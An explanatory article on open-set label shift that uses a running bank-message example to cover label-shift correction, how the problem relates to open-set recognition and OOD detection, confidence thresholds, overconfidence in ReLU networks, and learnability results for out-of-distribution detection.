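# Open-set label shift: new classes at test time, and whether in-context learning lets language models handle them

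## Classifiers, label shift and learning from a prompt

Open-set label shift is a change between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it later classifies. The proportions of the classes change and a class with no training examples appears, but the distribution of inputs within each known class stays the same. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) introduced the problem under this name in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*. Their motivating example was medicine, where diseases become more or less common over time and a new one, such as COVID-19, occasionally appears.

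Research on open-set label shift developed around classifiers whose designers fix the list of classes before training. The problem is different for large language models because a user can specify the classes in the prompt.

### Classifiers and softmax

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories, called classes. Suppose a bank uses one to sort customer messages into "lost card" and "failed transfer" so that each reaches the right team. Some months later, customers begin to write about crypto withdrawals, which belong to neither class.

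Real banks need longer lists of classes. In *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released BANKING77, a collection of 13,083 customer-service queries sorted into 77 classes. Some of the classes are very similar. For example, the query "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" contains the words "lost card" but belongs to the class for linking an existing card.

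To build the classifier, the bank's staff label old messages by hand, and these become the training data. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until the classifier gives high probability to the labels the staff chose. More labelled messages usually help. In the comparison by Casanueva and colleagues, the best accuracy on BANKING77 was about 85% with ten training examples per class and about 94% with the full training set.

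Test data are messages that were not used in training. The term can mean a labelled set that the developers hold back to measure accuracy, or the messages that arrive once the classifier is in use, which normally have no labels. Work on shifting data mostly concerns the second kind.

For each message the classifier computes one raw score per class. A raw score can be any number, negative ones included, so the scores are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by their total:

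```
probability of class i = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score) over all classes
```

Say an ambiguous message gets a raw score of 2.0 for "lost card" and 1.6 for "failed transfer". The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39 and 4.95. Dividing each by their total, 12.34, gives probabilities of roughly 0.6 and 0.4, so the bank sends the message to the lost-card team.

Training uses the same probabilities. The standard method, described in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), penalizes the classifier for each training message by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. If the correct class here is "lost card", the penalty is about 0.51. It would have been about 0.01 if the classifier had given that class a probability of 0.99.

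The softmax gives one probability for each class on the list, and these sum to one whatever the message contains. A fixed-list classifier is a model like this, which outputs a probability for each class on a list set at training.

### Two ways the data can change

A classifier that does well on held-out messages can be expected to do well once deployed only if the later messages come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of message appears with each label as often as before. A change in this distribution is called a distribution shift.

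No method can handle every possible shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which pictures of cats and dogs stay the same, but all the cats are now labelled dogs and all the dogs are labelled cats. No one could detect this change from unlabelled pictures alone. Every method must therefore assume that some part of the distribution stays fixed, and the two most common assumptions fix different parts.

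Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each class given a particular input does not. For example, customers might write shorter messages after the bank launches a phone app, but a message with a given wording is still as likely as before to be about a lost card.

Under label shift, the fraction of the data that belongs to each class (the class share) changes, while the inputs within each class look the same. Suppose the payment network has a bad month, and failed transfers climb from half of all messages to four fifths. Customers still describe a failed transfer in the usual way. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on data with 0.1% pneumonia cases. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients, although the disease looks the same on an X-ray as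 it did in August.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x), the distribution of the class y given the input x, stays fixed. Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) stays fixed. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives two other names for label shift, "prior probability shift" and "target shift".

Which assumption suits a problem depends largely on what causes what. Diseases cause symptoms, so a change in how common a disease is should not change its symptoms, and label shift is the natural assumption. The bank's case is similar, since the customer loses the card before writing. Label shift is still a fairly strong assumption, though. During a widespread outage, customers with failed transfers may start asking whether the whole system is down, which they never did before. The inputs within the class have then changed as well, so a correction that relies on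 label shift will be somewhat inaccurate.

### Correcting for new class shares

Under covariate shift, a classifier that gave the right probability for each message goes on giving it. Label shift breaks this. If failed transfers are now much more common, an ambiguous message is more likely to be about a failed transfer than it used to be, and the old probabilities are out of date. Bayes' rule shows by how much. For the training data it reads:

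```
p_train(y | x) = p(x | y) × p_train(y) / p_train(x)
```

The test data obey the same rule with their own shares:

```
p_test(y | x) = p(x | y) × p_test(y) / p_test(x)
```

The term p(x | y) carries no subscript because label shift keeps it the same in both. Dividing the second line by the first removes it:

```
p_test(y | x) = p_train(y | x) × [p_test(y) / p_train(y)] × [p_train(x) / p_test(x)]
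```

The last bracket depends on the message but not on the class, so it scales all the classes equally and we don't need to know it. We can instead multiply each probability by the class's test share divided by its training share, then rescale the results to sum to one.

Suppose the bank's training messages are split evenly between "lost card" and "failed transfer", while its test messages are 20% "lost card" and 80% "failed transfer", with no new class yet. The classifier gave the earlier ambiguous message a probability of 0.6 for "lost card".

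| Class | Classifier's probability | Test share ÷ training share | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost card | 0.6 | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.27 |
| Failed transfer | 0.4 | 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.64 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.73 |

The message now goes to the transfers team. With these shares, a message needs an original probability above 0.8 to stay in "lost card". The bank doesn't need to retrain the classifier, because the correction only adjusts its outputs.

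Even a better classifier would have needed the correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) works through a two-class problem with the same class shares, 50 to 50 in training and 20 to 80 in testing. The best possible classifier for the training data, with exactly correct probabilities, still needs adjusting when the shares change.

The recipe does need a calibrated classifier, meaning, for example, that about 60% of the messages to which it gives 0.6 for "lost card" really are about lost cards. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, point out that most classifiers, including deep neural networks, are not calibrated and are often overconfident. Overconfidence can go unnoticed until the shares change. For example, a classifier might give a message 0.9 for "lost card" when the correct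 figure under the training shares is 0.7. Both numbers lead to the same decision at first. After the correction, 0.9 becomes about 0.69 and the message stays with the same team, whereas 0.7 would have become about 0.37 and moved it to the other team.

The bank also has to know the test shares, and its incoming messages have no labels. Counting the classifier's own decisions gives a biased answer, because the classifier makes mistakes. Lipton and colleagues remove the bias by using the error rates from held-back labelled data. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of lost-card messages there, and wrongly puts 20% of failed-transfer messages in "lost card" too. Among the new messages it puts 34% in "lost card". If s is the true share of lost-card messages, then

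```
0.9 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.34
```

and s is 0.2, well below the raw count of 0.34. The step is legitimate because label shift leaves the messages within each class unchanged, so the error rates for each class carry over from the old data to the new. With more classes the single equation becomes a system of linear equations, built from a table of how often the classifier confuses each class with each other one. The method fails if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart at all, since the equations then have no unique solution.

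An older method, from Saerens and colleagues, starts from a guess at the test shares, uses it to correct every message's probabilities, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new guess. It repeats these steps until the guess settles. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier comparisons found this iterative method more accurate than the error-rate method, provided the classifier is calibrated first. Their own alternative starts from the messages on which the classifier is most confident and updates the shares one message at a time. It did better than the iterative method in their tests on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

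All of this concerns closed label shift, in which every class in the test data also appears in the training data. Lipton and colleagues formally require this because the correction can't handle a new class. The training share of crypto withdrawals is zero, so computing the ratio of test share to training share would mean dividing by zero, and the classifier has no probability for that class to multiply by the ratio.

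### Language models and prompts

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Like the bank's classifier, it ends in a softmax, but over a whole vocabulary instead of two classes. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step (Xiao and Zhu, 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). Pretraining is the model's first training, on a very large body of text, before anyone gives it a particular task. Nobody has to label this text by hand, because the actual next token is the correct answer.

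A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. It can describe a task, and it can also contain prompt examples, which are inputs with their labels. Doing a task from such examples, with no change to the model's weights, is in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that it worked across many language tasks with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. For the bank, a prompt with two examples and one message to classify could look like this:

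```
Message: I can't find my card anywhere. Class: lost card
Message: The payment to my landlord bounced back. Class: failed transfer
Message: I sent money on Monday and it never arrived. Class:
```

The model continues the last line, ideally with "failed transfer". Software around the model can restrict the answer to a set of permitted labels. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) did this in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, where they gave several models BANKING77 queries in much the same layout. Without that restriction, the model may write anything, including a label that is not on the bank's list.

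## What open-set label shift is and what it is not

Garg and colleagues define open-set label shift by three conditions. With the known classes numbered from 1 to k and the new class called k+1, they are:

```
p_train(x | y = j) = p_test(x | y = j)    for each known class j = 1, ..., k
p_train(y = j) > 0                        for each known class j = 1, ..., k
p_train(y = k+1) = 0
```

The first condition is the label-shift assumption, applied only to the known classes. The second is that every known class has some training examples, and the third is that the new class has none. The test shares can take any values, so a known class may grow, shrink or disappear, and the new class may make up most of the test data or none of it. The definition also doesn't restrict what the new class looks like. In the bank's case, k is 2 and crypto withdrawals are class 3.

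The bank has labelled training messages and a batch of unlabelled test messages. It wants to estimate the share of each class in the test data, including the new one, so that it can work out how many staff a crypto team needs. It also wants to train a classifier that gives each message a probability for each of the k+1 classes, so that the message reaches the right team.

With enough data, the bank can build the classifier once it knows the shares. Suppose the test messages are 20% lost card, 50% failed transfer and 30% crypto withdrawal. The word "wallet" appears in 10% of lost-card messages and 2% of failed-transfer messages in the training data, and in 21% of all test messages. Lost-card messages with the word make up 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the test data, and failed-transfer messages with the word make up 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The remaining 0.18 must be crypto messages. So a test message containing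 "wallet" has a probability of 0.18 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.86 of being about crypto, even though no crypto messages have been labelled. Finding the shares is the hard part, and it requires further assumptions about the new class.

### Special cases and forerunners

If no new class turns up, so that p_test(y = k+1) = 0, the problem is ordinary label shift.

If there is only one known class, open-set label shift becomes learning from positive and unlabelled data. The developer has labelled examples of that class (the positives) and an unlabelled mixture of it and everything else. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ecology. Field surveys record where a species lives but not where it is absent, and a sample of locations from the wider region contains both kinds, without labels. "Absent" is the new class here, because "new" means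 only that the training data have no labelled examples of the class.

*An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for data with both a new class and changing class shares before this setting was named open-set label shift. The paper's term for a new class is "augmented class", and work under that name has continued separately. For example, *On the Learning with Augmented Class via Forests* (2025) also assumes that the test data contain one more class than the training data.

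### How it differs from related problems

Several other research problems also involve classes without labelled examples. Their names are similar, and researchers don't always use them consistently.

| Problem | What it assumes | Data available | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-set label shift | Inputs within each known class look the same; shares may change; a new class may appear | Labelled examples of known classes; unlabelled test data | The share of every class, and a classifier for the known classes plus the new one |
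| Open-set recognition | Some test inputs may belong to no known class | Labelled examples of known classes | A known class or "unknown" |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Some test inputs come from a different distribution, usually from other classes | Labelled examples of known classes; some methods add outside examples | A decision to accept or reject each input, with no loss of accuracy on known classes |
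| Open-set domain adaptation | New classes may appear, and known classes may change in appearance as well as share | Labelled training data; unlabelled test data | A known class or "unknown" |
| Zero-shot learning | Developers know which new classes to expect | Labelled examples of known classes; names or descriptions of new ones | The particular new class |
| Novel class discovery | The unlabelled data contain only new classes, usually a given number of them | Labelled examples of known classes; unlabelled examples of new ones | Groups of inputs, one for each new class |

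Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection are nearly the same. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) concludes that in classification both look for inputs from unfamiliar classes and differ mostly in how researchers test them. A typical test of open-set recognition splits one dataset, for instance by training on six of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST and treating the other four as unknown. Tests of out-of-distribution detection usually add a second dataset, such as SVHN alongside CIFAR-10. Researchers also discourage extra training data in open-set recognition, and out-of-distribution detection covers more kinds of task. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), again names the test set-up as the main difference.

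Open-set label shift differs from both because it supplies unlabelled data that may contain the new class. A bank that uses out-of-distribution detection has to judge each message by itself, but with a month of unlabelled messages it could notice that a large group of them resembles neither known class. Most definitions of open-set recognition, including the one in the table, provide only labelled examples of known classes, but *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) describes it as having access to unlabelled test data.

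Open-set domain adaptation uses unlabelled test data. A domain is a setting from which data come, such as photographs or sketches, and domain adaptation aims to make a classifier trained in one domain (the source) work in another (the target). Panareda Busto, Iqbal and Gall extended this to target domains with categories that the source lacks (*Open Set Domain Adaptation for Image and Action Recognition*, 2019). Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues trained a network either to match a target image with the known classes or to reject it as unknown (*Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, 2018).

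Open-set label shift is a special case of this broader problem, and its restrictions make precise answers possible. No method can be guaranteed to work if the known classes can change in any way and the new class can bear any relation to them. Garg and colleagues complain that research on open-set domain adaptation has been guided by benchmark datasets, where the right answer seems obvious to a person but does not follow from any stated assumption.

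Zero-shot learning requires someone to have anticipated the new class. If the bank's staff write down "crypto withdrawal" and a sentence about what it covers, a suitable classifier can use that description to recognise such messages without any examples. In open-set label shift, the classifier gets no description of the new class, and it only marks messages as belonging to that class, without naming it.

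In novel class discovery, a method uses the known classes to learn what sort of grouping counts as a class, as Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues explain in their survey, *Novel Class Discovery* (2023). Without them, a clustering program might sort pictures of birds, flowers and fish by their main colour. Researchers then score the method only on the new classes, and all the methods in the survey take the number of new classes as given. *OpenCon* (2022) tackles a version closer to open-set label shift, in which the unlabelled data mix known and new classes and the number of new classes is unknown. It still aims to separate the new classes from one another, which open-set label shift does not require.

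### Known and unknown classes

Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, sort classes by what developers have at training time. The scheme comes from earlier work on open-set recognition, and its labels are easy to mix up:

- Known known classes have labelled training examples. "Lost card" is one.
- Known unknown classes have training examples but no class labels of their own. The bank might put spam and misdirected mail into a single background class.
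- Unknown known classes have no training examples, but developers know that they exist. Zero-shot learning is meant for these.
- Unknown unknown classes have no training examples, and developers don't know about them. Open-set recognition is meant for these.

Crypto withdrawals are an unknown unknown class when the bank trains its classifier, but the unlabelled test messages include examples of them. The survey calls a similar setting open-set semi-supervised text classification. Costache and colleagues judge that access to such examples, even unlabelled, gives methods a clear advantage over ordinary open-set methods.

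A class can change category without any change in the messages. When staff add the name "crypto withdrawal" to the list, that class becomes an unknown known class, and a few labelled examples then make it a known known class. With a language model, a user can make either change by editing the prompt.

### Hard cases

Suppose first that a known class splits in two. The bank's "lost card" class has always included thefts, which make up a quarter of its training messages, and the bank now wants a separate "stolen card" class. This split does not meet the definition of open-set label shift. Theft reports were already in the training data under the "lost card" label, and the "lost card" class has changed because it no longer includes them.

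Keeping the old label avoids the problem only while thefts stay at a quarter. If they rise to half, the typical "lost card" message changes and the first condition fails again. Chaudhari and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of indoor scenes labelled "shopping" or "workplace". Each class contains unlabelled subtypes, and their mix differs between training and test data.

If the training data had contained no theft reports, the answer would depend on how the bank labelled them. If thefts had their own label, they would be a new class and the definition could hold. If the bank counted them as lost cards, they would be a change within a known class, and the definition would fail.

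Splits like this are common in practice. *CLEO* (2024) describes an image dataset that went from 66 classes to 124, partly by dividing "billboard" into several kinds of sign. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving dataset that separates school buses from other vehicles as the cars are introduced in new cities. In its experiments, labelling new data with the finer classes worked better than relabelling the old data, although it leaves a training set with two inconsistent sets of labels.

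A new disease that changes how an old one presents also breaks the definition. During an epidemic, people with mild flu may stay at home, so the flu patients who reach a hospital are sicker than before. The first condition then fails for flu, and assuming that it holds can cause a large error. In a simple example, flu is the only known class and each patient has one main symptom. In the training data, half the flu patients have fever and half have a cough. In the test data, 20% of all patients have fever and 80% have a cough. If flu looks the same as before, at most 40% of the patients can have it, because a larger share would put more than 20% of all patients in the fever group. At least 60% must then have something new, but if flu has changed, all of the patients might have flu.

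Chaudhari and colleagues prove that a condition that is enough to solve the problem under label shift is no longer enough once the known classes can change in appearance. For any method, there are cases that meet the condition and have a perfect classifier, yet the method does no better than chance on them. The researchers expect such changes in appearance to be common in medicine, for example when slides of known and new tumour types come from different regions.

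The definition covers several new classes that arrive at once. Class k+1 can contain any inputs, so it can be a mixture of crypto withdrawals, mortgage questions and anything else without training examples, and its share is the total for all of them. Garg and colleagues built their experiments this way, choosing some classes at random, merging them into one and discarding the test labels. The merged class made up between 22% and 64% of the test data in their seven datasets. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Augmented Classes* (2022) likewise predicts one class for all the new ones because their number is unknown. With a single merged class, the bank learns how many messages fall outside its list but not how many teams it needs. The mixture may also change from month to month. The definition can still hold for each month separately, but a classifier built on January's messages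 may miss the new topics in March.

The last case is a training set that already had an "other" class. If "other" included some crypto messages, crypto withdrawals were not absent from training. When they become more common, the typical "other" message changes, so the definition fails for that class. If "other" contained only spam, the definition can hold when crypto withdrawals count as a class of their own, but not when the bank would file them under "other".

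Research on open-set domain adaptation has used both arrangements. According to *Adversarial Network with Multiple Classifiers for Open Set Domain Adaptation* (2020), the problem originally included images from unknown classes in both the training and test data, and Saito and colleagues removed them from the training data to make it more realistic. An "other" class can still be useful where the definition doesn't apply, but Costache and colleagues warn that a classifier trained with a background class struggles when the examples in that class don't reflect the variety of real inputs.

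### The connection to AI safety

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) matches particular kinds of distribution shift with particular safety problems. It connects open-set label shift with trustworthiness, by which the survey means that an AI system meets its users' expectations in a way that people can verify. A classifier trained only on dogs and cats has to label a monkey as one or the other. In a more serious example, a self-driving car passes an advertising board with a lifelike picture of a person. The picture resembles a pedestrian but belongs to none of the classifier's known classes, and the car's decisions depend on how the classifier responds. The survey recommends that the classifier report uncertainty instead of confidently choosing a known class.

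The argument is that open-set label shift requires a model to recognise inputs from outside its classes, and that this is a matter of measuring uncertainty. Most existing methods do this by giving each input an uncertainty score and rejecting it if the score is above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, they reject inputs from known classes, and if it is too high, they accept inputs from new ones.

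However, a classifier's uncertainty does not always show whether a message is from a new class. A message that could equally be about a lost card or a failed transfer leaves the classifier uncertain, though it belongs to a known class. A classifier can also confidently assign a message from a new class to a known one. Liu, Tang and colleagues themselves point to PULSE, a method from Garg and colleagues that learns to separate new inputs from known ones without computing an uncertainty score. They suggest that future work could convert the outputs of classifiers like this into calibrated uncertainty scores.

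The advertising board example is also closer to open-set recognition than to open-set label shift as Garg and colleagues define it. The survey's definition does not mention unlabelled test data, and a car has to respond to the first such board it meets. It can't wait to collect the batch of similar images that methods for open-set label shift use.

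## Why a fixed list of classes rules out predicting a new one, and what abstaining can repair

A fixed-list classifier cannot predict a new class because it can only output classes on its list. The bank's classifier divides all its probability between "lost card" and "failed transfer", so every message about crypto withdrawals gets a wrong label, however clearly the customer wrote it. In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) also conclude that, under open-set label shift, a standard classifier never correctly classifies examples from new classes unless developers know those classes in advance.

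### The ceiling on accuracy

Take the test shares from earlier, with 20% lost card, 50% failed transfer and 30% crypto withdrawal, and suppose the classifier labels 90% of the messages in each known class correctly. Its overall accuracy is

```
0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63
```

If the classifier labelled every message from the known classes correctly, its accuracy would be 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. More labelled messages about lost cards and failed transfers can therefore raise accuracy from 63% to at most 70%. Correcting for the changed class shares can't raise it above 70% either, because the correction only rescales probabilities that the classifier already gives. The bank may not notice the problem for some time, because its held-back messages all come from known classes and accuracy on them is still 90%.

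Adding a third output called "other" before training would not help if the staff have no examples for it. The training penalty depends only on the probability of the correct class, which is always "lost card" or "failed transfer". If the model assigns a lost-card message a probability of 0.90 for the correct class and 0.05 for "other", the penalty is about 0.11. Moving that 0.05 to the correct class cuts the penalty to about 0.05. Training therefore pushes the probability of "other" towards zero, at least on messages like those in the training data.

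### Whether a larger model would help

A larger model with the same output layer has the same ceiling. Xu and colleagues compared classifiers built on BERT-base and the larger RoBERTa-large. Both networks are pretrained on text, and developers then add an output layer with one score per class and train on labelled examples. The RoBERTa-large classifier was better at giving low confidence to messages it would get wrong, and its accuracy, averaged over different rates of abstaining, was 2.8 percentage points higher. It still could not output a held-out class, so abstaining was the best it could do on those examples. Even if a network learned about cryptocurrency in pretraining, an output layer with two scores can only use that knowledge to choose between two labels.

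A much simpler design can handle a new class without retraining. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026) describe the standard version in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*. A network turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a prototype vector represents each known class. The program compares the text's vector with every prototype and picks the closest.

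Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The prototype for "lost card" is (1, 0) and the one for "failed transfer" is (0, 1). A crypto message with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second, so it goes to the transfers team. The staff then label a few crypto messages, whose average vector, scaled to length one, is about (0.71, 0.71). This becomes the prototype for "crypto withdrawal". The same message has a similarity of 0.99 to it, so it now goes to the right team, without any change to the network's weights. Erlygin and Zaytsev use this ability to add classes in their tests on identifying who wrote a text, where the set of known writers is put together only at test time.

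A nearest-neighbour classifier is simpler still. It stores the labelled examples and copies the label of the closest one, so adding a few crypto examples adds the class. Both designs depend on a network that gives crypto messages similar vectors, and a better network will do this more reliably. But a better network wouldn't let the bank's original classifier predict the new class, because its list of classes is fixed. Even with an editable list, the prototype classifier, like the original, sends crypto messages to the transfers team until someone supplies examples of the new class.

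### Abstaining below a confidence threshold

If the bank keeps its list, it can at least let the classifier decline to answer. The usual rule takes the highest probability as the classifier's confidence:

```
if the highest probability > threshold:  give that class
otherwise:                               abstain
```

Erlygin and Zaytsev distinguish three errors that remain. In a false acceptance, the classifier gives a known label to a message from a new class. In a false rejection, it abstains on a message from a known class. In a misidentification, it gives a message from a known class the wrong known label.

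Suppose the bank receives 1,000 messages with the test shares above and sets a threshold at which the classifier abstains on 10% of known-class messages and 60% of crypto messages. Suppose also that the classifier would have mislabelled half of the known-class messages it abstains on.

| Messages | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 from known classes | 595 | 35 | 70 |
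| 300 about crypto | 0 | 120 | 180 |

Without a threshold, the classifier would have labelled 630 messages correctly and 370 wrongly. With the threshold, it gives 155 wrong labels and leaves 250 messages for staff to read. About 79% of its 750 labels are correct. If the bank counts abstaining on a crypto message as a success, the total is 775 out of 1,000, which is above the 70% ceiling. But abstaining does not raise the ceiling on correct labels. It keeps 180 crypto messages from going to the wrong team, and staff still have to work out where those messages belong.

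The threshold is less useful when the new class is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were about crypto, a threshold with the same error rates would set aside 99 known-class messages to catch 6 crypto ones. The bank can measure the false-rejection rate for each known class on held-back data, and under label shift those rates carry over to the test data. But it needs crypto examples to measure the false-acceptance rate, and it can learn the new class's share only if that share can be estimated from the unlabelled test messages.

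Researchers therefore often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen known-class example gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen new-class example, with ties counting half. A score of 100% means some threshold separates known-class from new-class examples perfectly. At 50%, confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling which example in such a pair is new.

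### Why confidence misleads

The softmax compares the raw scores only with each other. Suppose the message "My withdrawal hasn't reached my wallet" gets 1.0 for "failed transfer" and −2.0 for "lost card". The difference is 3, so "failed transfer" gets a probability of about 0.95. Subtracting 10 from both scores would leave that probability unchanged. The high confidence means the message resembles a failed transfer much more than a lost card, but it may not closely resemble either. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), a survey of research on unfamiliar inputs, gives this as the reason rejecting uncertain inputs is not enough, because an input can be unknown without looking uncertain.

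Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, traced the problem to the space far from any training example, which they call open space. They studied support vector machines, classifiers that in their simplest form separate two classes with a flat boundary. Every input on one side gets the same label, however far it is from the training examples. In their illustration, a classifier that has learned to tell dogs from frogs and birds puts a raccoon on the dog side, because nothing limits how far the dog region extends.

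They define open-space risk for a single class as a fraction:

```
open-space risk = volume labelled as the class and far from known data
                  ÷ total volume labelled as the class
```

Both volumes are measured inside a large ball that contains the training examples, because a half-space has infinite volume. Suppose, in one dimension, that the training examples of a class lie between 1 and 2, anything from 0.5 to 2.5 counts as near them, and the classifier assigns every value above 0 to the class. If we measure up to 10, the labelled stretch has length 10 and 8 of that is open space, so the risk is 0.8. If we measure up to 100, the risk is 0.98. Adding a second boundary at 3 would shorten the labelled stretch to 3, with 1 in open space, and lower the risk to about 0.33.

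Scheirer and colleagues' own classifier adds a second boundary of this kind. It sets both boundaries by minimizing a weighted sum of open-space risk and error on the training data. Without the error term, a classifier could keep its open-space risk low by recognizing almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that their definition of this risk ignores how likely different inputs are. It treats all open space alike, even where a new class is unlikely to appear. It also gives little protection against a new class that is close to a known one, as crypto withdrawals may be to failed transfers.

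Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a related result for neural networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU is a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate as the multiplier grows.

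Suppose that in this last region the two scores are 0.3a + 1 and 0.1a + 2, where a is the multiplier. At a = 10 the scores are 4 and 3, and the first class has a probability of 0.73. Its probability rises to 0.95 at a = 20 and to more than 0.999 at a = 50. The gap between the scores keeps growing, so the probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes in any region. They consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network.

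Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence that divides all the scores by a constant, only makes the effect appear at larger values of a. With a constant of 10, the probability in the example is about 0.71 at a = 50 but again above 0.999 at a = 500. A confidence threshold can't reject such inputs either, because the model's confidence on them is close to 1.

The result requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie in a fixed range. It also concerns extremely distant inputs, so it does not show that an ordinary crypto message will get high confidence.

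Nor does every classifier behave this way. In a radial basis function network, each score is a weighted sum over the training examples, and each example's contribution fades rapidly with distance. Far from all of them, every score is close to zero and the softmax gives nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough:

```
r² ≥ (1/γ) × log( A / log(1 + Kε) )
```

Here r is the distance to the nearest training example, γ sets how fast the contributions fade, K is the number of classes and A measures how much the classes' weights differ. Beyond this distance, every probability is within ε of 1/K. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.05, this distance is about 2.2, and both probabilities beyond it lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Such a network can detect distant inputs and abstain on them, but with a fixed list it still can't give the correct label to an input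 from a new class.

Hein and colleagues instead added noise images to the training of ReLU networks and penalized high confidence on them. In a stronger version, they searched around each noise image for the variation that made the network most confident and penalized high confidence on that variation. This reduced confidence on noise and on images from unrelated tasks, while keeping a similar error rate on the original task.

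### When detection can be learned

The results so far concern particular kinds of classifier, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any training procedure that uses only examples of known classes can be guaranteed to recognise inputs from new ones. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives the results in full.

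Detection counts as learnable for a family of classifiers and a set of possible situations if, as the training data grow, some procedure's expected error approaches the lowest that any classifier in the family could achieve. A single guaranteed rate of improvement must hold for every situation in the set. A situation consists of a distribution of known-class inputs, a distribution of new-class inputs and the share of inputs that comes from each.

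The first impossibility theorem puts no limits on how the known and new classes are distributed, and it shows that detection is then not learnable for any family of classifiers that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The difficulty comes from inputs that could belong to a known class or a new one. "My money hasn't arrived" might come from a customer with a failed bank transfer, which is a known class, or a failed crypto withdrawal, which is new. The best decision is to accept the message as a failed transfer if crypto messages are rare and to reject it if they are common. The training messages are the same in both cases, so the learning procedure produces the same classifier, which can't be best for both.

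Suppose, then, that known and new classes never share an input. Detection can still be impossible to learn. Fang and colleagues prove this for families that meet three conditions:

- The family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way.
- For every input, at least one classifier in the family rejects it.
- There is no finite limit on how many different inputs a classifier in the family can accept as known.

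A finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees that a family of classifiers can be learned, is not enough here because the training data contain no examples of what to reject. The researchers give an exact condition for fully connected neural networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. When known and new classes do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Messages of up to 20 words meet that condition, but there are far more possible messages than any training set could cover, so the guarantee has little practical value for the bank.

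More useful guarantees require narrower assumptions. If there are only finitely many possible known-class distributions and inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds: for each known-class distribution, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance both on the known classes and on every new-class distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

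Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, used a weaker definition of learnability, under which the amount of training data needed may differ from one situation to another, with no common limit. Even under this definition, and with no restriction on the classifier, keeping known and new classes from overlapping is not enough to make detection learnable. However many known examples the developer collects, the gaps between them might contain more known inputs or new ones. This result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

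Detection becomes learnable under the weaker definition if a minimum distance separates known and new inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri propose a general procedure that accepts an input only if it could not be new in any situation consistent with the training data. When the minimum distance is known, the procedure accepts inputs within that distance of a training example and rejects all others. If the known inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the same amount of training data is enough for every situation, which meets the stricter definition.

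Both results also hold without a minimum distance if the classes don't overlap and either the known or the new inputs have a sufficiently smooth probability density. In two or more dimensions, requiring the known inputs to fill a convex region, one without dents or holes, is not enough by itself. If the known inputs also have a probability density, it is enough for the weaker definition but not for the stricter one.

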